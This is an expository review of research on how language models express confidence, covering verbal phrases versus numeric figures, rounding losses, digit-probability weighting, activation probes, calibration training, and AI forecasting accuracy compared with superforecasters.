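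Yoon and colleagues conclude that numbers are inadequate for reliable confidence estimates. That conclusion is reasonable for someone who must take the numbers at face value. For the reasoning models, though, numbers ranked the answers better than phrases did, and a developer with a record of past answers can correct for overconfidence. Recalibrated numbers might therefore work better than phrases.

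The gain in AUROC may not come from finer steps either, since a model that mostly writes 90% or 95% uses few values in both formats. Rounding each model's numbers to ten bins and rescoring them would isolate the effect of the extra steps, as it did for the forecasting tournament.

### Two confidence levels can beat ten

The same study also shows how little AUROC depends on the number of confidence values a model uses. The researchers removed expressions such as "I think" and "maybe" from R1-Distill-Qwen's written reasoning, then asked the model for its confidence again. On TriviaQA, it then chose the 95% or 65% class almost every time. Its AUROC rose from 0.782 to 0.837, while its calibration error worsened from 0.042 to 0.109.

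Yoon and colleagues attribute the rise to the use of only two classes, and elsewhere call a similar effect an "unearned advantage". But using fewer values does not by itself raise AUROC. Merging two neighbouring classes raises it only if answers in the lower class were right more often than answers in the higher one. So either some of the original classes were in the wrong order, or the edited reasoning led the model to sort its answers differently. In both cases, the two classes separated right answers from wrong ones better than the wider range had.

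### Hedges that another model interprets

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion about discrimination. They tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The models expressed doubt in ordinary language, with words such as "probably" and "might", and also rated their uncertainty numerically. Averaged across models, ordinary language beat the next-best method by roughly 10% on both calibration error and AUROC.

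This method had no fixed list of phrases. A separate model, LLaMA-4-Maverick, scored the hedges in each response, so the result doesn't show that a handful of categories is enough. The score may also reflect things other than the hedges. Tao and colleagues found that small models often ignored the instructions or left out any sign of doubt, and that LLaMA-4-Maverick tended to mark those responses as highly uncertain. Many of them were wrong, so this raised the small models' AUROC without showing that the models could detect their own errors. The researchers checked LLaMA-4-Maverick's reliability only in a small experiment.

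Together, the studies don't show that either words or numbers are generally better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In the most direct comparison, by Yoon and colleagues, numbers did better by about 0.04 for reasoning models. The models tested are well behind today's leading ones.

Changing the format also can't give a model knowledge it lacks. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, found that stated confidence had an average AUROC of only 0.60 on both TriviaQA and another set of factual questions. Confidence also depended little on which answer the model had given. The difference in confidence between answers with different meanings was only 0.05 to 0.08 larger than the difference between rewordings of the same answer.

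### What models take phrases to mean

The system that writes a confidence phrase and the system or person that reads it may also attach different numbers to it. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared models' readings of 17 phrases with those of the 123 people in the survey that Tian and colleagues used. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 phrases and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median differed from the human median by 15 points for "likely" and by 10 points each for "probable" and "unlikely". Its medians matched the human ones for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even".

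Switching the prompt from English to Chinese moved some readings much further. The median for "we doubt" shifted by 40 points for GPT-4 and 65 for GPT-3.5.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could choose a suitable phrase from data. In one question, GPT-4 was given the heights of 20 specimens, 12 of them below 99, and had to choose one of five phrases, from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not", to describe how likely another specimen was to be below 99. GPT-4 was more consistent than random choice, but it tended to keep the same phrase across related questions with rising confidence levels. Offering five phrases instead of three improved one measure of consistency and worsened two others.

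Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, repeated this kind of test with 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model ten times what probability each of 11 phrases represents. On average, the models ranked the phrases in the same order as people did in a 1990 review of 20 studies, and their probabilities for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" were close to people's.

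The models gave most of the other phrases higher values than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. If a model writes "possible" to mean a calibrated 51% and a reader reads it as 37%, the expected Brier score worsens by 0.0196, more than 20 times the average loss from rounding to the nearest 10 points.

Asking for an explanation made most models more consistent with themselves but increased the differences between models. It also introduced errors, such as one trial in which GPT-5.4 nano reversed the scale and gave "impossible" a probability of 90%.

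### The round trip

Petridis and colleagues then tested whether each model converts consistently between numbers and words. They gave the model a random whole number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase to describe that probability. In a separate request, they asked the same model what number the phrase represents. They drew 30 numbers, 26 of them distinct, and repeated both steps five times for each, for a total of 150 trials per model. The error is the absolute difference, in percentage points, between the starting number and the model's final number.

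One source of error is having too few values. If a model returns only *k* different numbers, spaced as well as possible, each must represent a range 100/*k* points wide. A starting number is on average a quarter of that width from the middle of its range, so the average error is at least 25/*k*. For example, a model that always returns 50 (*k* = 1) has an average error of 25.

The other source of error is that the two mappings can disagree. A model might describe 62% as "likely" but read "likely" as 75%. More phrases wouldn't remove this error, because the model would still attach one meaning to a phrase when writing it and another when reading it.

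The last column below is 25 divided by each model's error, which gives the number of equal steps that would produce the same error if the model used them with perfect consistency.

| Model | Different values returned | Lowest possible error | Actual error | Equivalent equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
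| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 23 | 1.1 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 | 1.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 | 0.9 |

GPT-5.5 did best of the 19 models, but its 15 values preserved only about as much precision as five or six consistent values. Its average error of 4.5 points would add at least 0.0020 to a calibrated forecaster's expected Brier score, slightly more than rounding to seven equal bins would. Four models, including Mistral-7B, did worse than if they had answered 50 every time.

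The number of distinct values a model returns is a poor guide to its precision because inconsistency can inflate it. If a model reads the same phrase as 70 once and 73 another time, that counts as two values. GPT-OSS-20B returned the most values of any model but had nearly twice GPT-5.5's error. Gemma 4 8B chose about three different phrases in five attempts at the same number. GPT-5.4 almost always chose the same phrase, so its errors came mainly from having few values and from how it placed or interpreted those values.

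Petridis and colleagues mostly treat any error above the minimum as a sign that the mappings disagree, though they acknowledge in their appendix that some of it can come from badly spaced values. A vocabulary with several phrases above 90% and few near 60% does poorly on evenly spread numbers, even if the model uses it consistently. It might do well on real forecasts, many of which are close to 0% or 100%.

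The test also starts from a number that the researchers supply. It measures how much of that number's precision remains after it is translated into words, so a model could get a perfect score without being able to tell which of its own answers are right.

### Few categories and unclear boundaries

The earlier formula for rounding also gives the increase in expected Brier score when a confidence number is translated into a word and back. Suppose an AI forecaster's calibrated estimate is 62%, it writes "likely", and the reader converts that to 75%. The expected Brier score rises from 0.2356 to 0.2525, an increase of (0.62 − 0.75)² = 0.0169. Rounding 62% to 60% would have added only 0.0004.

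Having few categories and leaving their boundaries unclear contribute separately to this loss. Suppose the forecaster uses "likely" for everything from 60% to 70%, as in the list by Yoon and colleagues, and its estimates are evenly spread over that range. Giving them all the same label adds 0.0008 to the loss on average, even if the reader knows to interpret "likely" as 65%. If the boundaries are unclear and the reader interprets it as 75%, that adds another (0.65 − 0.75)² = 0.01, which is 12 times as much.

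Publishing a numerical range for each phrase removes the second kind of loss if the forecaster and reader both follow the list. The reader then converts "likely" to 65%, and the loss on the 62% estimate falls from 0.0169 to 0.0009. Some loss remains because the reader still can't tell whether the forecaster meant 62% or 69%. Wider ranges increase this loss. The middle of the ODNI directive's range for "likely" is 67.5%, which gives a loss of 0.0030 on the same estimate. Only narrower ranges, and therefore more phrases, can reduce this part of the loss.

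A shared list of what each confidence word means matters more than the choice of words. GPT-3's use of "john" and "sam" shows this, since the names convey no confidence level on their own, but a reader with the list can interpret them as clearly as percentages rounded to five values. Without a list, a reader has to rely on ordinary usage, which varies between subjects and cultures, according to *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026).

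Showing a model the ranges doesn't necessarily improve its judgement. Yoon and colleagues' main experiment used the same ten phrases with their ranges in the instructions. The average AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.74 with the ranges and 0.75 without them, and on NonambigQA it was 0.70 either way. Calibration error was slightly higher with the ranges on both sets of questions. These comparisons exclude Qwen3's thinking mode because its main results are identical to those for another model, QwQ, which suggests a copying error.

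A published range also doesn't correct overconfidence. If a model is right only 70% of the time when it uses "almost certain", a list that defines the phrase as 90–100% gives readers a specific but wrong figure. Tian and colleagues addressed this by fitting each phrase's value to the model's actual accuracy, but this requires a record of its answers to similar questions. It also adds no new categories, so readers still can't distinguish between the confidence of two answers with the same phrase.

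## Measurements of confidence inside the model

When a model marks two answers "95%", it may have come close to writing a lower number for one of them. If so, the coarse figures partly reflect how the model reports confidence, and someone with access to the model's internals could recover finer ones. Otherwise, extra digits would add no information.

### Weighting the digits

Qwen3-32B writes each digit of a number as a separate token. Before writing "95", it gives a probability to every possible tens digit and then to every possible units digit. Someone who reads only the "95" throws those probabilities away. The finer figures that Merdjanovska and colleagues calculated use them as follows:

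$$\text{confidence} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \times P(\text{tens digit}=d) \;+\; \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \times P(\text{units digit}=d)$$

Suppose the model gives the tens digit a probability of 0.8 of being 9, 0.15 of being 8 and 0.05 of being 7. The tens contribute 72 + 12 + 3.5 = 87.5. After writing the 9, the model gives the units digit a probability of 0.7 of being 5, 0.2 of being 0 and 0.1 of being 8, so the units contribute 3.5 + 0 + 0.8 = 4.3. The weighted figure is 91.8. If the model had put nearly all its probability on 9 and then 5, the figure would be close to 95, so the method can distinguish between two replies that both read "95%".

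The formula treats the two digits as independent, which they aren't. A model that had started with 8 might have given the units digits different probabilities, but an interface normally gives probabilities only for the text the model wrote. The resulting error is small. In the example, the model had a 20% chance of starting with another digit, and even the most extreme units digits in those cases would change the result by less than one point. A figure of 100 needs separate treatment, because the formula would count its first digit as ten.

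The weighted figure is the average of the numbers the model might have written. Asking the model for the number many times, with the answer held fixed, would give nearly the same average but take much more computation.

The model wrote only eight different values for the 872 film reviews, while the weighted figures took 630, and up to 2,227 on the other datasets. These counts are very weak evidence of how many levels of confidence the model has. Any change in the text shifts the digit probabilities slightly, so most reviews get their own number whether or not the shift reflects a difference in confidence.

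The next table gives Merdjanovska and colleagues' averages over the four datasets. The second column shows how many answers received one of a method's five most common values.

| Method | Share on five values | AUROC | Calibration error | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain figure | 92% | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7 |
| Weighted digits | 1% | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1.7 |
| Average of four stated figures | 45% | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8 |
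| Two guesses, each with a figure | 93% | 0.689 | 0.202 | 2.3 |
| Probability of the answer's own token | 0% | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0 |

Weighting the digits raised AUROC by 0.009, which is small next to the noise in these tests, since purely random confidence scored 0.482 instead of the expected 0.5. However, two methods that score the same answers share much of that noise. Asking the model for its two best guesses raised AUROC more but left the confidence figures as clustered as before. The probability of the answer's own token was the least clustered measure in the table and the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones.

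Merdjanovska and colleagues also asked for confidence from 0 to 9 instead of 0 to 100. Qwen3-32B used seven values on the film reviews, and across the four datasets its confidence was about as useful for deciding which answers to reject as it was on the longer scale.

### Choosing which answers to reject

Finer figures are arguably most useful for that kind of decision. A company that sorts reviews automatically might keep the confident answers and send the rest to a person. If it wants 98% of the answers it keeps to be correct, it has to find a confidence cut-off that achieves this, and eight values give it few cut-offs to choose from.

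With plain figures, rejecting 23.6% of the film reviews gave an accuracy of 97.9%, just short of the 98% target. The next available cut-off rejected 39.7% and gave 98.7%. With weighted digits, the company could reach 98% by rejecting 28.1%, so 11.6% of the reviews would no longer need manual checking.

The saving depends heavily on the choice of target. At the 23.6% cut-off, the model kept about 666 reviews and got 14 of them wrong. With one fewer error, the plain figures would have passed the 98% target there, and the weighted digits would have saved nothing.

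The company could also have reached a point between the two cut-offs more simply, by rejecting reviews at random from the group between them. This group held about 140 reviews, all with the same stated confidence, and the percentages imply that seven of them were wrong. Random rejection would raise accuracy to 98%, on average, once about 26% of all reviews had been rejected. At this target, then, the weighted digits did no better than a random choice among tied reviews, so there is no sign here that the extra cut-offs came with a better ordering of those reviews.

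An accuracy-rejection curve plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected at every confidence cut-off. Researchers often summarise it by the area underneath. Coarse confidence gives only a few points on the curve, so the area depends on how researchers fill the gaps between them. Many join the points with straight lines, but Merdjanovska and colleagues argue for steps, which keep accuracy constant until the next real cut-off.

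Straight lines overstate the performance of coarse scores most at the end of the curve, where accuracy is set by convention to 100% once every answer has been rejected. Suppose a method gives its top score to 80% of answers, and 75% of those are right. No cut-off can separate these answers, so accuracy stays at 75% however many of them the user rejects. A straight line instead climbs from 75% to 100%, which overstates the area under the curve by 0.10.

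Measuring agreement among four sampled answers has this weakness because all four often agree. Of the five methods that Merdjanovska and colleagues compared, it had the largest area under the curve when the points were joined by straight lines (0.808) and the smallest when they were joined by steps (0.683).

In the middle of the curve, straight lines are more defensible, because a user can get close to them by rejecting tied answers at random. Steps ignore that option, so they slightly underrate coarse scores. The choice determines whether finer figures appear to win. With steps, weighted digits score 0.736 and plain figures 0.713, but with straight lines plain figures score 0.758. AUROC gives tied answers half credit, which is equivalent to rejecting them at random, and on that measure the two are nearly level.

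Weighting the digits also requires token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't provide. If an interface gives the twenty most likely tokens, those should usually include all ten digits.

### Asking about the alternatives

Methods that need only the model's text work with any chatbot. One such method averages several stated confidence figures. With four samples, this raised AUROC from 0.661 to 0.678 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.691 to 0.705 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. Asking for two guesses did slightly better for both models, at about a third of the cost.

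The advantage of two guesses suggests that models give a more informative figure when they have to consider other possible answers. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, extended this by asking models to list every plausible answer and divide 100% among them, with a "none of the above" option for questions that have no fixed list of answers.

| Model and questions | AUROC: one figure | AUROC: two guesses | AUROC: full distribution | Brier: one figure | Brier: full distribution |
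|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, multiple choice | 0.648 | 0.734 | 0.760 | 0.263 | 0.163 |
| GPT-4.1, open questions | 0.679 | 0.705 | 0.718 | 0.288 | 0.210 |
| DeepSeek-V3, multiple choice | 0.689 | 0.707 | 0.733 | 0.264 | 0.178 |
| DeepSeek-V3, open questions | 0.712 | 0.671 | 0.731 | 0.301 | 0.215 |

GPT-4.1's gain of 0.112 on multiple-choice questions is about twelve times what Qwen3-32B gained from weighted digits, though the models and questions differed. GPT-4.1 had information about its likely errors that a single figure didn't capture, and changing the question was enough to get more of it.

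Requiring the probabilities to add up to 100% was an important part of the method. Without that rule, GPT-4.1's AUROC on multiple-choice questions fell to 0.680. Dividing each unconstrained probability by their total afterwards brought it back up to 0.750. On open questions, the same division lowered AUROC from 0.733 to 0.674, so rescaling does not reliably improve the estimates.

The approach also fails on some tasks. On olympiad mathematics, AUROC for the small model Qwen3-4B fell from 0.741 with a single figure to 0.653 with a distribution. Wang, Ma and Liu suggest that a chain of mathematical reasoning leads to one result, so the model has few real alternatives to weigh.

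### Where the stated figure comes from

Asking a better question improves a model's stated confidence, which implies that the usual figure leaves out some information. To look for this information directly, researchers need a model whose internal workings they can read and change. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token.

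In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind traced stated confidence through the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. They showed the model a trivia question with its own earlier answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They wanted to know whether the model works out its confidence when asked for it or has already done so by the end of the answer.

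The researchers focused on the line break right after the answer. A model of this kind reads from left to right, so its activations at the line break can't depend on a later request for its confidence. If those activations already contain the confidence, the model must have formed it without being asked.

In the steering experiment, the researchers averaged the activations for 25 high-confidence answers and for 25 low-confidence answers, then took the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference at the line break made the model state higher confidence in other answers, and subtracting it made the model state lower confidence. Making the same change one token later had no effect. Steering worked best at layers 21–25 for the line break and at layers 30–35 for the colon just before the model writes its confidence. This order is consistent with the model storing its confidence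 early and retrieving it later.

The patching experiment replaced the answer's tokens with meaningless averages, which reduced the model's stated confidence to the lowest confidence phrase. Restoring the original activations at the line break, in a single layer, recovered about 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none.

The line break might hold only a description of the answer, from which the model later judges its confidence. To test this, the researchers swapped line-break activations between unrelated questions. Giving a low-confidence answer the activations of a high-confidence one raised the model's stated confidence, though the text of the question and answer was unchanged. Swaps in the other direction lowered it. Both shifts were larger than any produced by control swaps between equally confident answers.

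Finally, they used a shorter prompt that requested a digit from 0 to 9, and blocked the colon from drawing on particular earlier tokens. Blocking access to the line break changed the stated digit about 21% of the time, while blocking access to the question and answer changed it about 10% of the time, no more than a control did. With the longer list of phrases, blocking the colon's direct access to the line break had no effect, probably because the information could still reach the colon through the many tokens in between.

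The main results also held for a smaller Qwen model. In Magistral Small, which reasons at length before answering, patching and swapping worked as before, but erasing the activations at the line break made no difference. The reasoning text carried much the same information.

### Richer, but not clearly more accurate

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether stated confidence merely repeats the model's token probabilities. Six summaries of those probabilities, such as their average and their minimum over the answer, together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence. The activations at the line break explained a further 38%. The researchers conclude that the model's evaluation of its answer is richer than the token probabilities alone.

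That 38% is variation in what the model states, which is a different matter from whether it is right. The average token probability had an AUROC of 0.75 for correctness, slightly above the 0.71 for stated confidence. So most of what shapes the stated figure lies outside the token probabilities, yet the figure is no better a guide to errors. (This ranking may not hold elsewhere. Kim and Kang show that the better of the two measures can change with the method of comparison, even for the same answers.)

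*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes stated and token-based confidence as "lossy readouts" of a richer internal state, because a model's activations predicted both, and neither added much to them. But the extra detail in that state would help a reader only if it were related to accuracy, and the activations separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for token-based confidence.

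The experiments also don't show how many confidence levels are usable. Gemma had only ten phrases to choose from, and the swaps compared only high confidence with low. Stronger steering produced larger average shifts, but this doesn't establish a continuous scale, because an average over 200 questions can change smoothly even if each reply jumps between two or three phrases.

One result does suggest that the levels are blurred. Gemma rated the same answers twice, once with the instructions before the question and once with the instructions after the answer, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.63. If both sets are equally noisy readings of one underlying confidence, and both the confidence and the noise are normally distributed, comparing single ratings would put two answers in the wrong order about 18% of the time when their true levels are one standard deviation apart. Much smaller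 differences would be very hard to detect from one reply.

### Probes for correctness

Kumaran and colleagues mostly looked for activations that predict the confidence a model will state. Researchers can instead train a linear probe to predict from the activations whether the model's answer is right. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Researchers fit the weights using answers they have already marked as right or wrong.

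*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fitted probes on 10,000 trivia questions for two open reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. The probes read the activations between the end of the reasoning and the start of the answer. On four sets of factual questions, the probes beat the models' stated confidence on AUROC, Brier score and calibration error in every comparison.

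For example, Qwen3-14B got only 27% of answers right on EntityQuestions, which the probe had not seen in training. The model's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.455, far worse than the 0.196 that a constant confidence of 27% would have scored. The probe had a Brier score of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.812 for stated confidence. The gain was less useful on SimpleQA, a set of obscure questions, where Ministral's AUROC rose from 0.53 to only 0.63.

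Other studies had similar results. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes outperformed stated confidence in open models across three subject areas, and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that a probe was better calibrated than a forecasting model's own figures. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found that a model's activations showed it was working from corrupted intermediate results, while its stated confidence mostly just separated plausible-looking answers from implausible ones.

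A model that keeps writing "95" can have finer information about its accuracy than it reports. Most of that information is about which questions the model can answer. When Xi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was only 0.65 for Qwen and 0.64 for Ministral. Picking the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as taking a majority vote.

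Probe scores are also less stable than their decimal places suggest. Xi and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B multiple-choice MMLU questions, each with the options in four different orders. After they allowed for sampling noise, a question's probe score had a standard deviation of 5.1 points across the four orders. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, it was 6.6 points. If all of this variation is noise, it reduces accuracy as much as rounding exact probabilities to steps of about 18 and 23 points, which would leave four to six levels.

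Some of the movement may be justified, because the order of the options can affect a model's chance of being right. But a difference of one or two points between two probe scores still means little.

A probe cannot find every error either. When Qwen3-14B gave the same wrong answer in all four orders, the probe still scored that answer 0.67 on average.

### Teaching a model to state what the probe finds

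Users can't run a probe on a commercial chatbot through a text-only interface, because it doesn't give them the model's activations. A developer can, and can also train the model to state the probe's result. Xi and colleagues had Qwen3-14B answer trivia questions, replaced the confidence in each reply with the probe's score as a whole percentage, and trained the model's base version on the edited replies. In a variant of the experiment, they gave all the replies to a question the same figure, the average of their probe scores.

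The table compares these with ordinary recalibration, which adjusts the stated figures to match past accuracy, and with *ConfTuner* (2025), which uses a form of the Brier score to train the model's probabilities for the possible confidence figures, such as every whole number from 0 to 100.

| Qwen3-14B | Trivia AUROC | Trivia Brier | Other factual AUROC | Other factual Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
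| Original stated confidence | 0.825 | 0.184 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
| Recalibrated | 0.825 | 0.128 | 0.714 | 0.236 |
| Trained on each answer's probe score | 0.928 | 0.092 | 0.783 | 0.147 |
| Trained on each question's average | 0.930 | 0.090 | 0.785 | 0.141 |
| ConfTuner | 0.913 | 0.100 | 0.815 | 0.136 |

Recalibration improved the Brier score but could not improve discrimination, because it leaves the answers in the same order. Training improved both. The trained models in the table also answered slightly more questions correctly, but a version with unchanged accuracy still reached an AUROC of 0.926 and a Brier score of 0.096 on trivia. Recalibration alone would have produced nearly two thirds of that version's improvement in the Brier score, and the rest came from ranking the answers better.

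Training the model with the same confidence figure for every answer to a question worked at least as well as training it with a separate figure for each answer, so the probe's finer distinctions between those answers evidently did not help.

### Training on a proper score

Reinforcement learning does without a probe. The model answers a question, states its confidence as a probability *c*, and receives a reward of

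$$y - (c - y)^2$$

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty is the Brier score, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right.

This can improve calibration without improving discrimination. When Wang, Ma and Liu trained Qwen3-4B this way with a single confidence figure, its Brier score on multiple-choice questions improved from 0.426 to 0.340, but its AUROC fell from 0.658 to 0.624. On open questions, its AUROC rose from 0.645 to 0.742.

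Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trace part of the problem to the narrow range of figures that models use before training. Reinforcement learning can only reward a figure that the model tries. They prove that the training signal for or against each figure is proportional to the model's probability of writing it. If a model writes 95 nearly every time, it gets almost no chance to learn when 40 would be better.

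Their remedy is an extra round of training before reinforcement learning. They had Qwen3-8B attempt each mathematics problem 50 times, then gave each attempt a confidence label by averaging the share of the 50 attempts that were right with that attempt's own score, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 60% were right, for instance, a right attempt got 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. They then trained the model on equal numbers of examples for each of 100 confidence values.

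On average across eight sets of mathematics problems, the extra round raised the number of distinct values from about 16 to 87, and AUROC from 0.824 to 0.863. The finer figures don't necessarily explain the better discrimination. The extra round without reinforcement learning lowered AUROC on general questions from 0.657 to 0.612, so teaching a model to use the whole scale doesn't by itself teach it which value to give each answer. With another reward method, which used a 0–9 scale, the extra round raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.684 to 0.797 while the number of distinct values rose only from 8.5 to 10.

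Wang, Luo and colleagues also ran the whole procedure with four different confidence scales, the most direct test of granularity in these training studies.

| Values allowed | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, general | Calibration error, mathematics | Calibration error, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (low, medium, high) | 0.796 | 0.677 | 0.159 | 0.203 |
| 10 (0 to 9) | 0.841 | 0.694 | 0.141 | 0.167 |
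| 21 (steps of 0.05) | 0.861 | 0.712 | 0.121 | 0.193 |
| 101 (steps of 0.01) | 0.863 | 0.713 | 0.086 | 0.182 |

Going from three values to ten clearly improved AUROC, and going from ten to 21 improved it a little more. Going from 21 to 101 raised it by 0.003 on mathematics and 0.001 on general questions. When the researchers repeated the 101-value training with three random seeds, AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.002 on mathematics and 0.007 on general questions, so gains that small could easily be due to chance.

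The researchers credit the finest scale with better calibration, and on mathematics its calibration error was the lowest by 3.5 points. But rounding to the nearest 0.05 changes a figure by at most 2.5 points, so differences between the training runs probably account for some of the gap. On general questions, the ten-value scale had the lowest calibration error of the four.

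## Records of AI forecasts on real questions

Forecasts of future events are a demanding test of stated confidence because nobody can look up the answers. They also allow a comparison with superforecasters, who lost more accuracy than other people when their forecasts in the Good Judgment Project were rounded. If AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters, fine distinctions in their stated confidence might also be worth keeping.

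### How accurate AI forecasters are

ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from prediction platforms and half from data series such as share prices. In early 2026, superforecasters led the best AI systems by 0.017 Brier points (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*). In July 2026, the test's organisers announced that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The top system, from the company Cassi, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms.

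The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in July 2024, and a statistical adjustment allows for the different questions that AI systems have answered since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these people worked largely alone, although superforecasters normally do better in teams, and that they hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. The Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, and the results don't appear to be out yet.

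Metaculus uses more recent human forecasts. Each season, it compares the median forecast of the ten best bots with that of ten professional forecasters chosen for their records. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bots gave to what happened and p is the probability the professionals gave it.

| Season | Bot team's average score against professionals |
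|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result, published on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), is close to a tie (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that bots held five of the top ten places partway through the summer in the Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete directly. AI systems overtook the general public earlier. By October 2025, the median member of the public ranked 22nd on ForecastBench.

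A gap of 0.26 points is 0.0026 in the log score. Rounding calibrated, evenly spread forecasts to the midpoints of ten bins adds about 0.004, so rounding one team's forecasts could change its score by more than the measured gap between the teams. But the p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points for that gap, so either team could be several points better.

### Forecasts made with the market price in view

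ForecastBench's figures are a poor guide to how finely an AI system can judge probabilities, because in many entries the system is given someone else's probability before it answers. For questions from prediction platforms, the test supplies the platform's forecast from ten days earlier. If that forecast is 37% and the AI system also answers 37%, the second digit came from the platform's users.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of public ForecastBench data, measured how much seeing the market price improves forecasts. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores about 50. The organisers' baseline models had a median score of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9. On 11 August, superforecasters, who also saw the price, scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

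Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, which they could have copied. None did significantly better after a correction for testing so many entries, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters did when tested individually. Some systems seem to add very little to the market price. In one highly ranked anonymous entry, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price. The system may have copied the price, but independent forecasts of near-certain events would also be close to it. Precision to a whole percentage point in these records therefore can't be credited to an AI system without comparing its forecasts with the market price.

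### An estimate of the rounding loss

No published study appears to have rounded AI forecasts and rescored them. The earlier formula gives an estimated loss of about 0.0008 Brier points for rounding to the nearest 10 percentage points and 0.0002 for rounding to the nearest 5. The loss from rounding to the nearest 10 is about a twentieth of the 0.017 gap between AI systems and superforecasters in early 2026, and about 1% of the superforecasters' Brier score of 0.083 on ForecastBench's market questions.

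Forecasts lose much more accuracy from being slightly out of date than from being rounded. On 3,175 ForecastBench questions, Dominus found that market prices from the day forecasts were due had a Brier score of 0.0767, while prices from ten days earlier scored 0.0843. The difference is about nine times the estimated loss from rounding to the nearest 10 points.

The estimate assumes that a system's forecasts are calibrated and evenly spread within each bin, but either assumption may be wrong. If the last digits are mostly noise, the true loss is smaller and may even be a gain. The loss is also smaller if the forecasts cluster on multiples of ten.

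Published studies only partly describe how AI forecasts are distributed. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested four now-old models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The median and most common forecasts were close to 50%. With the plainest prompt, the standard deviation was 18.5 points, compared with 28.9 for forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If such forecasts were calibrated, rounding them to the nearest 10 points would lose about 2.4% of their Brier value, compared with 1% for evenly spread forecasts. The study doesn't report how many forecasts were multiples of five or ten.

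Newer systems answering ForecastBench questions probably give forecasts near 0% or 100% much more often, since half of the market prices there are within five points of one or the other. These forecasts need to be treated separately, because rounding 2% to 0% adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score but makes the log score infinite if the event happens.

ForecastBench's data would allow a direct test of how rounding affects accuracy. It contains 423,396 resolved forecasts on market questions, and some systems have answered about 3,000 of these questions. By the earlier formula, 3,000 questions are about enough to detect the loss from rounding one system's forecasts to seven equal bins, if the questions are independent. The test should also compare each forecast with the market price, to check whether any useful digits come from the system rather than from the market price.

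### Telling a model to avoid round numbers

Schoenegger and colleagues also tested an instruction not to favour round numbers, one of 37 variations on a basic prompt. Four models answered 100 ForecastBench questions with each version, and the researchers compared every forecast with the one the same model gave under the basic prompt.

The Brier score was 0.011 worse with the round-number instruction. In a single comparison, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 4% of the time, but after correction for 37 comparisons the figure is about 25%. The study therefore doesn't show that the instruction does harm, but it also gives no reason to use it.

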